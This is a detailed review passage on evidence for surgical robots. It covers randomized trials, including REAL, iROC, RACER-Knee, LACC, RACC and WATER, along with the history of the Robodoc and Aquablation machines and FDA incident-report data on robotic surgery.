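Corrigan and colleagues tested whether this affected the result. Roughly every three months, surgeons reported how many operations of each kind they had done, and the researchers estimated each surgeon's experience on the day of each operation. They fitted a model in which the robot's effect could vary with that experience.

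| Surgeon's previous robotic operations | Odds ratio for conversion, robot against keyhole | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.97 | 0.43 to 2.17 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.27 to 1.18 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.08 to 0.84 |

In this model, the odds ratio is multiplied by 0.341 each time the natural logarithm of the surgeon's robotic experience rises by one, so it roughly halves each time that experience doubles. A surgeon with 30 robotic operations gets almost no advantage from the robot, while one with 100 has about a quarter of the odds of converting that they would have without it.

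The researchers planned the analysis in advance, and each surgeon did both kinds of operation, so the robot group did not simply have better surgeons. But the trial had only 47 conversions, and the link with experience was only just significant (*p* = 0.042). Experience was also not assigned at random, so surgeons who had done 100 robotic operations may also have had better-trained teams. If the formula is extended to 500 operations, far more than any surgeon in the trial had done, it predicts that the robot would cut the odds of conversion by about 95%, which is hard to believe.

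The learning curve differs between operations. *The evolution of robotic-assisted thoracic surgery* (Kuzmych, Lococo and colleagues, 2026) reports that surgeons need 20 to 40 robotic lung operations to become proficient and keep getting faster after 100. In a trial of surgery on the esophagus, surgeons became proficient after about 35 robotic operations, compared with 69 keyhole ones. But for lung surgery, the robotic curve was about as long as the keyhole one, or slightly longer, when researchers measured it by failed operations instead of operating time.

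Trials with beginners therefore tend to underestimate what a robot can do, while trials with experts will overestimate how well it works in a hospital that has just bought one. Silva-Vaz and colleagues prefer the robot for middle and low rectal cancer only in centers with established expertise and enough cases, and would keep expert keyhole surgery elsewhere. This is a sensible reading of the REAL trial, which included only experienced surgeons at busy hospitals in one country.

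Robotic lung surgery has not shown a clear advantage over keyhole surgery, even when experienced surgeons operate. Kuzmych and colleagues describe the RVlob trial, in which three-year survival was 94.6% with robotic surgery and 91.5% with keyhole surgery. This showed that robotic surgery was not unacceptably worse, but did not show that it was better. In ROMAN, a smaller trial of 83 patients, recovery and complications did not differ significantly, although surgeons removed more lymph nodes with the robot.

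### Robots against open surgery

The newest trials comparing robotic with open surgery are of pancreatoduodenectomy, in which the surgeon removes the head of the pancreas with part of the bowel and bile duct, then joins what is left. It is among the most dangerous common cancer operations. STITCHES's *Robotic pancreatoduodenectomy is as safe as open surgery and speeds recovery* (2026) summarizes a pooled analysis of four randomized trials with 745 patients. Major complications affected 34% of patients after robotic surgery and 32% after open surgery, and patients recovered about two days sooner after robotic surgery.

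PORTAL, a recent trial of pancreatoduodenectomy, took place in busy hospitals with specially accredited surgeons. ReachMD's *Robotic Versus Open Pancreatoduodenectomy in the PORTAL Trial* (2026) reports earlier recovery with the robot and similar rates of complications and death. The robotic operation took 300 minutes, compared with 270 for open surgery, and cost more. Neither result shows how much the robot itself contributed to the faster recovery.

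Two trials of robotic bladder removal tested different things. RAZOR enrolled 350 patients at 15 US centers and tested whether robotic surgery controlled cancer about as well as open surgery. After two years, 72.3% of the robotic group and 71.6% of the open group were alive and their cancer had not progressed. The robotic group did 0.7 percentage points better, with a 95% interval from 9.6 points worse to 10.9 points better. This ruled out a result 15 points worse, which was the researchers' target, but the interval still includes differences that patients would care about.

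The British iROC trial compared recovery after robotic and open bladder removal in 338 patients with bladder cancer, according to The ASCO Post's *Postoperative Outcomes With Robot-Assisted vs Open Radical Cystectomy for Bladder Cancer*. The primary outcome, analysed in 305 of them, was the number of days alive and out of the hospital in the first 90 days after surgery. The median was 82 days after robotic surgery and 80 after open surgery. The adjusted difference was 2.2 days (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 3.85).

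Two days in 90 is a small gain, but the difference in complications matters more. Blood clots affected 1.9% of robotic patients and 8.3% of open patients, and wound problems affected 5.6% and 16.0%, according to HealthDay's *AUA*. Avoiding the long cut could easily explain both differences. Surgeons in iROC built the new route for urine inside the body, whereas those in RAZOR built it through an open incision, which lost part of the advantage of robotic surgery. iROC's robotic patients reported a better quality of life at five weeks, but there was no significant difference after 12 weeks. The trial excluded people with earlier abdominal surgery or pelvic radiotherapy, according to The ASCO Post, so its results may not hold for the hardest cases.

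Surgeons now use robots for most prostate removals in the United States, but the main randomized trial against open surgery found almost no difference for patients. *Robotic surgery for prostate cancer achieves similar outcomes to open surgery* (Mayor, 2016) describes the trial, in which researchers in Brisbane, Australia, randomly assigned 326 men to robotic or open surgery. The primary outcomes included urinary and sexual function. At 24 months, Medicine Matters reports, urinary scores out of 100 were 91.33 with the robot and 90.86 with open surgery, and sexual function scores, also out of 100, were 45.70 and 46.90.

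A blood test suggested that the cancer had returned in 4 men (3%) after robotic surgery and 13 (9%) after open surgery. Among the men followed up, the difference was about 6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 12. The researchers advised caution about this result, partly because the trial had not standardized the men's care after surgery.

Another limitation of the Brisbane trial is that one surgeon did all the open operations and another did all the robotic ones, according to BJU International. A difference in skill between them could look like a benefit of the robot or hide one. More patients would not fix this, because the trial would still have only two surgeons. After the 12-week results, The ASCO Post quoted the researchers as advising patients to "choose an experienced surgeon they trust" instead of a technique. That advice fits the evidence from ROLARR.

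Kidney transplantation is a more recent candidate for robotic surgery. In *Robot-Assisted Kidney Transplantation Shows Fewer Complications*, Thornber (2026) reports fewer complications than with open surgery, but no significant difference in the primary outcome.

### Knee replacement

In knee replacement, surgeons make much the same incision with or without a robot, so a trial comparing the two methods measures the robot's effect fairly directly. The RACER-Knee trial, published in August 2026, used Stryker's Mako, a robot with which the surgeon still holds the saw. Trials of machines that do the cutting themselves need to be considered separately.

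Thirty-three surgeons at 10 British hospitals replaced joints in 339 patients, some with a robot and some without. The primary outcome was the Forgotten Joint Score, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when patients notice their artificial joint less. After a year, the average score was 49.2 with the robot and 50.2 without, according to HealthDay (2026). After adjustment, the score was 1.5 points lower with the robot, with a 95% interval from 7.5 points lower to 4.5 points higher. Sixteen patients in each group had a serious adverse event.

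This negative result is much more informative than ROLARR's. Vaishya (2026), in *RACER-Knee Trial*, notes that the researchers had set 12 points as the smallest difference worth detecting, and the interval rules out a difference that large. It also rules out the 5.6-point advantage at one year that *Robotic-assisted total knee arthroplasty with MAKO is associated with improved functional outcomes* reported after pooling six earlier studies. The results of those six studies varied widely, and many earlier knee studies did not hide from patients which operation they had received.

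The robot was more accurate, leaving the leg's final alignment an average of 2.0 degrees off the plan, compared with 2.8 degrees without it. Patients may not notice a difference of 0.8 degrees, or the plan may have been wrong for them, in which case following it more closely wouldn't help. Edward Davis, one of the trial's two leaders, said in the University of Warwick's *Robotic assisted knee replacement gives the same patient outcomes* that surgeons need to better understand the ideal position for a knee replacement. The researchers will follow the patients for ten years, which could show whether better-aligned joints last longer.

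### Cervical cancer

Surgeons treat many early cervical cancers with a radical hysterectomy, which removes the womb, the cervix and some of the tissue around them. By the mid-2010s, keyhole and robotic surgery had largely replaced the open operation in many hospitals, mostly because patients recovered faster. The LACC trial then found that more patients died after keyhole or robotic surgery than after open surgery.

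*Challenges and Controversies in the Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer* describes LACC as a trial at 33 centers that aimed to show that minimally invasive surgery was no worse than open surgery. Its safety committee stopped it in June 2017, after 631 women had joined, because of an imbalance in deaths. At 4.5 years, an estimated 86.0% of women in the minimally invasive group were alive and free of cancer, compared with 96.5% in the open group, a difference of 10.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.7 to 16.4).

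The first estimate of the risk of death was very uncertain because few women in either group had died. *Novel Treatment Concepts for Cervical Cancer* gives a hazard ratio of 6.0, with an interval from 1.77 to 20.3. Trials that stop early also tend to exaggerate an effect, since they stop when the gap is at its widest. In the final analysis, the estimate fell to about three times the risk, but the survival gap did not shrink. Houston Methodist, the lead researcher's hospital, reports overall survival of 90.6% after minimally invasive surgery and 96.2% after open surgery, a gap of 5.6 percentage points, compared with 5.2 points at three years in the first report.

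Only 50 of the 319 women in LACC's minimally invasive group, or 15.6%, had robotic operations. NEJM Journal Watch reports that results were similar for robotic and keyhole surgery, but 50 women are too few to establish this. If seven of them had relapsed or died, matching the 14% in the whole group, the true rate for robotic surgery could have been from about 6% to 27%. LACC therefore provides strong evidence against minimally invasive surgery in general, but only weak evidence about robotic surgery.

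Nobody is certain why the women did worse. *Controversies and Advances in the Personalized Surgical Treatment of Cervical Cancer* lists possible causes, including tumor size, surgeons' skill and the uterine manipulator, a device inserted to move the womb that may disturb the tumor. The danger seems to remain even when tumors are small. A review of women with tumors under 2 cm found a 68% higher risk that the cancer would progress or the patient die after minimally invasive surgery. Surgeons may be able to reduce the spread of cancer cells by closing off the top of the vagina before removing the womb.

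A surgeon using a robot works through the same kind of small incisions and can use the same manipulator. If either of these causes the problem, steadier instruments would not solve it, so LACC is a good reason to be wary of robots until a trial shows otherwise.

The RACC trial, which compares robotic with open surgery for cervical cancer in 900 women, could provide that evidence. Its first results appeared in October 2026. Karolinska Institutet's *Similar recovery after robot-assisted and open surgery for cervical cancer* (2026) reports complications during the operation in 5.7% of the robotic group and 10.0% of the open group. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 1 to 8 percentage points. Most of the extra complications in the open group were minor.

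Within 30 days the advantage had disappeared. Complications occurred in 33.4% of patients who had robotic surgery and 34.8% of those who had open surgery, and recovery was similar. This is surprising because small incisions should help most in the first month. It also weakens the main argument for taking any extra risk with the cancer.

RACC's primary outcome is survival without recurrence, which researchers are still tracking. Another trial, *ROCC/GOG-3043*, is comparing disease-free survival three years after robotic and open operations. Until one of these trials has recurrence results, open surgery is the safer choice for most women outside a trial.

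### Blinding and funding

Patients and doctors who know which operation took place may judge the results differently. RACER-Knee's researchers took unusual steps to prevent this. The University of Warwick's *RACER Information for Participants* says the robotic system needs two extra cuts of about 1 cm in the leg, so patients who had the ordinary operation could receive them too. Everyone had the same scan beforehand, and staff masked the operation notes.

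Blinding is much harder when one group has a long abdominal wound. In iROC, doctors who expected robotic patients to recover faster could have sent them home earlier, and a difference of two days is small enough for this to matter. Expectations are less likely to explain a fourfold difference in blood clots. Conversion also depends on judgment, since the surgeon decides when to stop using the robot. In REAL, the pathologists who examined the tissue did not know which operation each patient had received, so the finding about its edges is more trustworthy than the questionnaire results about function.

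Manufacturers have paid for some of this research. Stryker covered the extra cost of robotic surgery in RACER-Knee but took no part in analyzing the results, according to the University of Warwick. Karolinska Institutet lists the Intuitive Foundation, a charity founded by da Vinci's manufacturer, among RACC's funders. Neither trial has produced the result a manufacturer would want, which is some reassurance. Cancer Council Queensland, a charity, funded the Brisbane trial, and British public money paid for ROLARR. A manufacturer can still influence the evidence by choosing which questions to fund, and a trial that compares a robot with open surgery is more likely to favor the robot than one that compares it with keyhole surgery.

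### Cost

Robotic operations usually cost more. *What Do Randomised Trials Reveal About Robotic Surgery?* reports that operations in ROLARR cost an average of $13,668 with the robot, compared with $12,556 for keyhole surgery, mainly because the robotic operations took longer and used more expensive instruments. In RACER-Knee, the robot added about £950 and 10.5 minutes to each operation.

Health economists divide the extra cost of a treatment by the extra health it buys, measured in quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. At an illustrative limit of £25,000 per quality-adjusted life year, an extra £950 would have to buy 0.038 of a year, or about 14 days in full health. RACER-Knee's patients gained no measurable benefit from the robot in the first year, so it was not cost-effective over that period. It could become cost-effective if knees replaced using the robot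 need fewer repeat operations.

The economic case for the robot is better in rectal cancer. Silva-Vaz and colleagues cite a national Spanish study, ROBOCOSTES, in which robotic surgery cost about €920 more per patient but was still cost-effective because patients gained more quality-adjusted life-years. If a robot added $1,100 to the cost of an operation, as in ROLARR, and prevented 2.4 local recurrences in every 100 patients, as in REAL, each recurrence prevented would cost about $46,000. That could be good value, since a recurrence in the pelvis is painful, expensive to treat and often fatal.

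These figures depend heavily on how often a hospital uses its robot. A robot that cost $300,000 a year to own and maintain would add $3,000 to each operation if the hospital did 100 a year with it, but $750 if it did 400. A hospital with few suitable patients therefore pays more per operation, and its surgeons get less practice.

### Results by operation

In the table, "benefit" and "harm" mean that randomized trials found a statistically significant difference. "No difference" means that researchers tested for a difference and did not find one, although a small one may exist.

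| Operation and comparison | Complications and early recovery | Later function or quality of life | Cancer control and survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rectal cancer, against keyhole | Benefit in REAL; no difference in ROLARR | Benefit in REAL; no difference in ROLARR | Benefit for local recurrence in REAL; no difference in overall survival |
| Lung cancer, against keyhole | No difference | Unknown | No difference at three years |
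| Pancreatoduodenectomy, against open | Benefit for speed of recovery; no difference in major complications | Unknown | Unknown |
| Bladder removal, against open | Benefit: fewer clots and wound problems, two more days at home | Benefit at five weeks; no difference after 12 weeks | No difference at two years |
| Prostate removal, against open | No difference in quality of life at 12 weeks | No difference at two years | Unknown; fewer early recurrences in one trial |
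| Cervical cancer, against open | Benefit during surgery; no difference at 30 days | Unknown beyond the first month | Unknown for robots; harm from minimally invasive surgery as a whole |
| Knee replacement, against ordinary instruments | No difference | No difference at one year | Does not apply |

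## How have patients fared when the machine itself made the cut?

Robots that carry out a preset cutting plan have operated on patients since 1992, and they provide the only large body of evidence from patients on machines that act on tissue by themselves. They have mostly cut as accurately as their makers promised, and much of the harm came from things the plan did not cover. Surgeons had to expose and stretch the muscle around the thigh bone so that a robot could reach it, and a water jet that removes prostate tissue opened blood vessels it could not seal.

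### Robodoc and the hip

Many hip implants have a metal stem that must fit tightly inside the top of the thigh bone. Surgeons usually make the cavity by hammering in toothed rasps of increasing size, which can split the bone. The Robodoc robot instead mills the cavity to a plan the surgeon has approved. *Results of total hip replacement using the Robodoc surgical assistant system* (Schulz, Seide and colleagues, 2007) traces Robodoc to work at IBM's Thomas J. Watson Research Center from 1986.

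The first US trial randomly assigned patients to Robodoc or hand rasping and followed 127 hips for a year. X-rays showed that implants fit better in the robotic group. Three thigh bones broke during surgery in the manual group and none in the robotic group, but the robotic operations took longer and patients lost more blood. Hip function was the same in both groups. German hospitals adopted the machine quickly, and by March 2001 one hospital in Frankfurt had used it in more than 3,800 hip operations.

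A later German trial found that the robot placed implants more accurately, as its designers intended, but had a serious reliability problem. Honl, Dierk and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of robotic-assisted and manual implantation of a primary total hip replacement*, randomly assigned 154 patients to robotic or manual surgery. The patients' legs differed in length by an average of 0.18 cm after robotic surgery and 0.96 cm after manual surgery, and the robotic group's implant stems sat straighter in the bone. But the system failed in 13 of the 74 robotic operations (18%), and the surgeons had to finish those by hand. Robotic operations took 107 minutes on average, compared with 82 for manual ones.

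The new hip dislocated in 11 of the 61 patients whose robotic operation was completed (18%), compared with 3 of the 80 patients operated on manually (4%). Eight robotic patients needed another operation because of repeated dislocations or a pronounced limp, and in all eight the surgeons found a torn tendon of the gluteus medius, a muscle that steadies the pelvis during walking. No manual patient needed another operation for these reasons. Two years after surgery, the two groups had the same hip scores.

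The 61 robotic patients don't include 13 whose operations the surgeons finished by hand, which makes the comparison less fair than a randomized trial should be. But even if none of those 13 had a dislocation, counting them would still have put the robotic group's rate at 15%, about four times the manual rate.

Honl and colleagues blamed muscle damage for the dislocations. *No functional impairment after Robodoc total hip arthroplasty* describes how that damage could have happened. The robot needs a wider opening than a surgeon does, especially around the bony knob where the gluteus medius attaches, and a rigid holder has to keep the leg turned outward and pulled across the body. However, the study found that Robodoc patients walked no worse than others. It included only 25 of them, and a few torn tendons might not show up in their average gait.

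Other trials make it less likely that the milling itself caused the dislocations. *Comparison of Surgical Time, Short-term Adverse Events, and Implant Placement Accuracy*, which pools randomized trials of hip replacement, reports 12 dislocations with robotic surgery (4.4%) and four with manual surgery (0.7%). If Honl and colleagues' trial is among those pooled, it accounts for 11 of the 12 robotic dislocations, leaving one across all the other robotic groups. The way surgeons reached the bone in that trial is therefore a better explanation than the robot's cutting.

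Breakdowns were a more general problem. Schulz and colleagues reported on 97 of 143 hip replacements done with Robodoc and found technical complications directly related to the robot in nine (9.3%). They judged the clinical results equal to those of manual surgery, but they had no comparison group and lacked complete follow-up for about a third of the hips.

Robodoc did protect patients from broken thigh bones. *Comparison of Patient-Reported Outcome Measures Between Robotic-Assisted and Manual Total Hip Arthroplasty* describes a later trial with five fractures in the hand-rasped group, a statistically significant difference from the Robodoc group. A patient with fragile bone might reasonably have accepted a longer operation to lower the risk of a fracture, but not an 18% chance of dislocation. Some German patients went to court over their injuries. According to *Cement Removal from the Femur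 Using the ROBODOC System*, the FDA cleared an improved Robodoc in 2008, 16 years after the robot was first used on a patient.

### From Robodoc to TSolution One

Surgeons began using Robodoc for knee replacements in 2000. *A Perspective on Robotic Assistance for Knee Arthroplasty* describes the first 100 in Frankfurt. The leg's alignment matched the plan exactly in 97 and was within 1 degree in the other three, though the exact matches are probably due in part to rounding. Surgeons had to finish five of the operations by hand because of technical problems.

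The best long-term evidence is a Korean trial, *Does Robotic-assisted TKA Result in Better Outcome Scores or Long-Term Survivorship* (2020). One surgeon in Seoul performed robotic or manual knee replacements, assigned at random, on 1,406 patients, and the researchers followed most of them for an average of 13 years. *Computer and robotic*, a review of knee studies, identifies the robot as Robodoc. After 15 years, 98% of the implants in each group were still sound. Knee scores were 93 with the robot and 92 without it, and complications were equally common. The researchers could not recommend widespread use of the robot because it added time and cost.

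Surprisingly, the legs in the robotic group were no better aligned either. The surgeon replaced nearly 2,000 knees in six years, so his manual cuts may have left the robot little to improve. A less practiced surgeon might gain more from it. The same review lists three smaller long-term comparisons of Robodoc with manual surgery. In two, robotic and manual implants lasted about equally well. In the third, 97.1% of robotic implants and 92.3% of manual ones lasted ten years, but the manual group had only 42 knees, so the gap amounts to about two implants.

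The FDA cleared Robodoc's successor, TSolution One, for knee replacement in October 2019. Innolitics' *TSolution One Total Knee Application* (2019) reproduces the agency's summary of the trial behind the clearance. Eight surgeons at six US sites operated on 115 patients, all with the robot, and 15 of the patients (13.0%) ended up with a leg more than 3 degrees out of line. The manufacturer compared this with published figures for 1,376 manual knee replacements, in which the rate was 32%.

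That comparison is weaker than it looks because the manual figure measures how far legs were from a straight, neutral axis, while the robotic figure measures how far they were from the surgeon's plan. The two measures are the same only if every surgeon planned a neutral leg. The patients, surgeons and X-ray methods also differed. The manufacturer aimed to show that the robot could halve the rate of poor alignment. The observed rate was 59% lower, but the statistical analysis supports with high probability only a reduction of about 37%.

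The safety results are more convincing. None of the trial's 115 patients had any of the seven serious complications it tracked, which together affect about 7.6% of knee replacement patients, so the true rate with the robot is very likely below about 2.6%. Three patients had stiff joints that doctors had to loosen under anesthesia. In one patient, the team left behind two small tacks that help the robot find the bone again if the leg moves, but the patient did well without another operation.

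None of this shows that patients walk better or keep their implants longer because a machine milled the bone. Liow, Chin and colleagues noted the shortage of good long-term data in *THINK surgical TSolution-One® (Robodoc) total knee arthroplasty* (2017). The Korean trial has since supplied some for the older machine, and those data showed no advantage.

### How Aquablation works

In many older men, the prostate grows until it squeezes the urethra and makes it hard to urinate. The standard operation is transurethral resection of the prostate (TURP), in which the surgeon passes an instrument up the urethra and shaves away tissue with an electrically heated wire loop. In Aquablation, Procept's AquaBeam robot removes the tissue with a jet of salt water.

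According to *Updates in Urologic Robot Assisted Surgery*, the surgeon first inspects the bladder with a viewing tube, then inserts the water-jet probe through the urethra as far as the bladder neck. A rigid arm attached to the bed locks the probe in place. An ultrasound probe in the rectum shows the prostate, and the surgeon outlines the tissue to remove on the image, avoiding the ducts that carry semen. The jet then moves along the prostate and rotates, cutting to the outline while the surgeon watches on live ultrasound. Because the surgeon draws the outline on a current image after the water-jet probe is locked, no earlier scan has to be matched to the patient.

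*Five-year outcomes for Aquablation therapy compared to TURP* (Gilling, Barber and colleagues, 2022) reports the main trial, WATER. The trial randomly assigned men with prostates of 30 to 80 ml to Aquablation or TURP at 17 sites in four countries, and 181 had surgery. For three years, neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them knew which operation each man had received. Cutting took an average of 4 minutes with the Aquablation jet and 27 with the TURP loop. The whole procedure took about as long either way (40 and 36 minutes) because the surgical team still had to insert the probe, map the prostate and stop the bleeding.

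| Result in WATER | Aquablation (116 men) | TURP (65 men) |
|---|---|---|
| Complications counted in the main safety measure, 3 months | 26% | 42% |
| Loss of ejaculation | 7% | 25% |
| Complications needing treatment (grade 2 or higher) | 20% | 23% |
| Fall in symptom score (out of 35), 6 months | 16.9 points | 15.1 points |
| Fall in symptom score, 5 years | 15.1 points | 13.2 points |
| Started medication again within 5 years | 1 man | 7 men |
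| Had another prostate operation within 5 years | 6 men | 1 man |

The robot relieved symptoms about as well as TURP, and the small differences in its favor could be due to chance. Its safety advantage came almost entirely from preserving ejaculation, which matters a good deal to many men. This advantage is plausible because the surgeon can leave the ejaculatory ducts out of the planned cut and the jet does not heat the tissue around them.

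Gilling and colleagues also report that men were 51% less likely to need further treatment, either medication or surgery, after Aquablation than after TURP (6.0% against 12.3%). Most of the TURP patients who needed more treatment only took medication, whereas six of the seven Aquablation patients who needed it had another operation. There were too few cases for either difference to be statistically reliable, so the trial does not establish that Aquablation lasts longer.

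### The bleeding problem

A hot wire seals many small vessels as it cuts, but a water jet does not. In WATER, only one Aquablation patient needed a blood transfusion. But in WATER II, which studied larger prostates (80 to 150 ml) and had no comparison group, surgeons relied on an inflated balloon to press on the wound, and 9.9% of patients needed a transfusion. *Initial Experience Performing Cautery-Free Waterjet Ablation of the Prostate* (2022) reports significant bleeding in 25% of one group treated without cautery (sealing vessels with heat).

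Surgeons tried pulling harder on the balloon, rinsing the bladder differently and applying clotting agents, but none of these worked reliably. *Focal bladder neck cautery associated with low rate of post-Aquablation bleeding* (Elterman, Foller and colleagues, 2021) describes a technique that did. The jet leaves a layer of loose, fluffy tissue 8 to 15 mm deep, while the wire loop reaches only about 4 mm, so a surgeon who cauterizes the fluff misses the vessels beneath it. From late 2019, surgeons first scraped the fluff away at the bladder neck and then sealed the vessels they could see.

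Among Aquablation patients, transfusions fell from 3.9% of 801 earlier patients to 0.8% of 2,089 later ones, and returns to the operating room for bleeding fell from 4.4% to 0.6%. The later patients had larger prostates on average, which makes the fall more impressive. But the data came from the manufacturer's complaint tracking, which depends on surgeons reporting problems, and most of the authors had consulted for the company. Surgeons may also have become more willing to tolerate mild bleeding without giving blood. The improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. In the later group, 15 of the 17 transfusions occurred in a surgeon's first five Aquablation procedures, so surgeons still have a learning curve when the robot cuts automatically.

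The remedy meant more work for the surgeon. In this series, rinsing the bladder, changing instruments, sealing the vessels and inserting a catheter took almost 20 minutes on average, several times the jet's cutting time in the WATER trial.

Results in large prostates have otherwise held up. *WATER versus WATER II 5‐year update* found that average symptom scores fell from about 23 to 7 in both studies and stayed there for five years. *WATER III* (2026) compared Aquablation with laser enucleation, in which the surgeon peels out the enlarged tissue with a laser, in prostates of 80 to 180 ml. Only some of the patients were randomly assigned to a treatment. UroToday's *Aquablation versus Transurethral Laser Enucleation of Large Prostates* (2026) gives the 12-month results for 186 men. Symptom scores improved by about 15 points in both groups. The laser removed more tissue and improved urine flow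 more, but only 23% of men kept normal ejaculation after it, compared with 86% after Aquablation. Early on, 9.3% of the laser group and none of the Aquablation group had persistent leakage of urine with exertion. Procept paid for the trial, according to EAU's *Waterjet surgery for an enlarged prostate can offer relief* (2025).

A man choosing between them has to weigh urinary flow against sexual function, and the robot's way of cutting seems to make that choice possible. It is much harder to attribute the robot's advantage to automation itself, because a water jet guided by hand might also spare the ejaculatory ducts, and no trial has compared a hand-guided jet with the robot's.

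### Spines, teeth and eyes

Most spine robots only hold a guide at the planned angle while the surgeon drills. *Robot-assisted spinal surgery* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an exception, ORTHBOT, which drives thin metal wires into the vertebrae by itself, under supervision, to mark the path for screws. Researchers have tested it in randomized and multicenter studies, but only on this task. Across spine robots generally, Li and colleagues have moderate confidence that screws go in more accurately, but they find no consistent improvement in how patients say they feel. A robot that removes part of a vertebra by itself has so far worked only on cadavers.

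Dental robots drill the jaw for an implant along a path the dentist has approved. Controlled studies of them have mostly measured how closely the implant's position matches the plan, which is a poor guide to whether the implant lasts. In prostate biopsy, the Mona Lisa robot positions the needle guide but the doctor inserts the needle, so its results are weak evidence about machines that enter tissue by themselves.

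Laser eye surgery is the most common operation in which a machine makes the cut, although it involves no robotic arm. The surgeon approves a pattern, and mirrors steer a laser beam that removes a thin layer of the cornea. A camera tracks the pupil so that the laser can adjust its aim when the eye moves and stop if the eye moves too far. The cutting usually takes less than a minute, and the surgeon can interrupt it by lifting a foot from a pedal. Dry eyes and glare at night are common side effects, even when the laser cuts exactly as planned.

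### Learned policies in patients

All these machines cut along a set path. As of December 2026, there seems to be no published case of a robot cutting, clipping or sewing a patient's soft tissue under a learned policy. *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* found no such case among policies trained by trial and error, and Nordqvist wrote in September 2026 that surgeons still control operations in hospitals. Both sources could have missed an unpublished first attempt.

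Machines with more limited roles have been used on patients. Moon Surgical's Maestro, the camera arm with learned tracking, does not touch the tissue being operated on, and the stent-graft robot that Liang and colleagues tested in four people did not make any cuts.

### Why the abdomen is harder

The machines that have worked in patients had several advantages that a robot sewing bowel or removing a gallbladder would lack.

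| | Bone mill | Aquablation | Laser eye surgery | Sewing bowel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locating the tissue | Bone is rigid and clamped | Live ultrasound | Camera tracks the eye | Tissue moves with breathing and with every touch |
| Approving a plan | Before surgery | Minutes before the cut | Before the cut | Plan may need revising after each stitch |
| Stopping early | Surgeon can finish by hand | Surgeon can finish with a wire loop | Laser can usually resume | Bowel stays open until someone finishes |

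STAR, the robot that sewed pig intestine, also had more time in which something could go wrong. It needed about an hour, while the jet in the WATER trial cut for 4 minutes.

Approving a plan is perhaps the hardest of these to reproduce. Ultrasound shows the prostate before the jet starts, but a surgeon removing a gallbladder has to expose the tubes first. People did that step for SRT-H. Much of the skill is in deciding what to cut, which a surgeon can't approve in advance.

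Automating a single step comes closer to meeting the conditions than automating a whole operation, and it is a more promising first test in humans. A robot could place one clip on a duct that the surgeon has exposed and identified, using a fresh image and waiting for approval before it closes the jaws. Its role would be more like that of the Aquablation machine than that of a surgeon. The clip would take seconds, and until the jaws closed, the surgeon could stop the robot without leaving the patient worse off.

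Such a test should measure complications across the whole operation as well as the accuracy of the clip. Robodoc produced excellent leg lengths and stem angles in the German trial, but measuring only those would have missed the torn tendons.

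## What do registries and incident reports show that trials miss?

REAL, one of the largest trials of robotic surgery, had fewer than 600 patients in each group, so a complication that affects one patient in 500 would have appeared about once per group. Trials also tend to use experienced surgeons and end after a few years. Records of ordinary care cover far more patients and include beginners' operations, but those patients were not randomly assigned to robotic surgery.

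| Source | What it can detect | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | New or unusual kinds of failure | No count of operations, and uneven reporting |
| Insurance claims | Differences in rare injuries | Patients and surgeons differ between the groups |
| Joint registries | Repeat surgery over many years | Little information about pain or movement |
| Recalls | A specific fault in a product | No count of the patients harmed |

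### Incident reports from 2000 to 2013

MAUDE is the FDA's public database of medical device incidents. *Reported Events Associated With Spine Robots* explains that manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report an incident if a device may have contributed to a death or injury. Manufacturers and importers must also report a malfunction that could injure someone if it happened again. Hospitals can choose whether to report such malfunctions, and doctors and patients can choose whether to report any incident.

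Alemzadeh and colleagues analyzed 10,624 reports on surgical robots from 2000 to 2013, when US surgeons did about 1.75 million robotic operations. The reports included 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 malfunctions. Manufacturers and distributors filed about 98% of the reports. A 2026 review, *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, still calls this the most comprehensive analysis, although the robots in those reports are now at least 13 years old.

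| Malfunction | Reports | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces falling into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Electrical arcing or damaged tip covers | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Instruments moving without a command or not working | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Lost or blurred video | 275 | 18 | 0 |

Some reports fall into more than one row. Arcing injured patients most often, in about one report in six.

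The robots did not cause all 144 deaths. The researchers read 86 death reports from before 2013. Reporters blamed the ordinary risks of surgery in half of them and a mistake by the surgeon or staff in six, and gave no cause in 27. Device malfunctions contributed to the injury in 62% of the 410 injury reports from the same years.

Deaths were about nine times as common in heart, chest, and head and neck surgery (52.2 per 100,000 operations) as in gynecology, urology and general surgery (5.7 per 100,000). This is probably because the operations are harder and surgeons have had less practice doing them with the robot.

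All these figures are likely too low. MAUDE contained malfunction reports for 0.46% of operations, whereas hospitals that published their own figures found malfunctions in about 3%.

### Why more reports need not mean more risk

The number of reports in a year depends on how many operations surgeons do, how often something goes wrong, and how often somebody reports it. Suppose something goes wrong in 1% of operations. In the first year surgeons do 10,000 operations, and staff report 10% of the 100 problems, which makes 10 reports. A few years later surgeons do 100,000 operations, and staff report 32% of the 1,000 problems, which makes 320 reports. That is 32 times as many reports, although the operation is exactly as risky as before.

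Alemzadeh and colleagues found that the annual number of incident reports about surgical robots rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of robotic operations rose tenfold. Reports per operation therefore rose about threefold, which could reflect greater risk, more reporting or both. More reporting probably explains much of the rise, because the manufacturer changed how it reported broken instrument cables in 2012, and the FDA and the press raised concerns about robots in early 2013.

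Reported injuries and deaths stayed at about 83 per 100,000 operations from 2007 onward. That is somewhat reassuring, but a steady rate of reports indicates a steady risk only if the share of injuries that were reported also stayed the same. The researchers assumed that few serious injuries went unreported because manufacturers must report them.

### Newer reports and recalls

Later analyses have covered single specialties. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) found 521 MAUDE reports on robotic hip replacement from 2017 to 2021. The reports described 546 events, 56% of which were hardware failures during the operation.

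The newest analysis, *Failure modes of robotic-assisted arthroplasty platforms in Australia* (Rowe and Rowe, 2026), found 140 reports on joint-replacement robots from July 2012 to December 2025. ROSA had 46 and Mako had 45, but similar counts do not show that they are equally reliable. If surgeons had used Mako three times as often as ROSA, Mako would have had about a third as many reports per operation.

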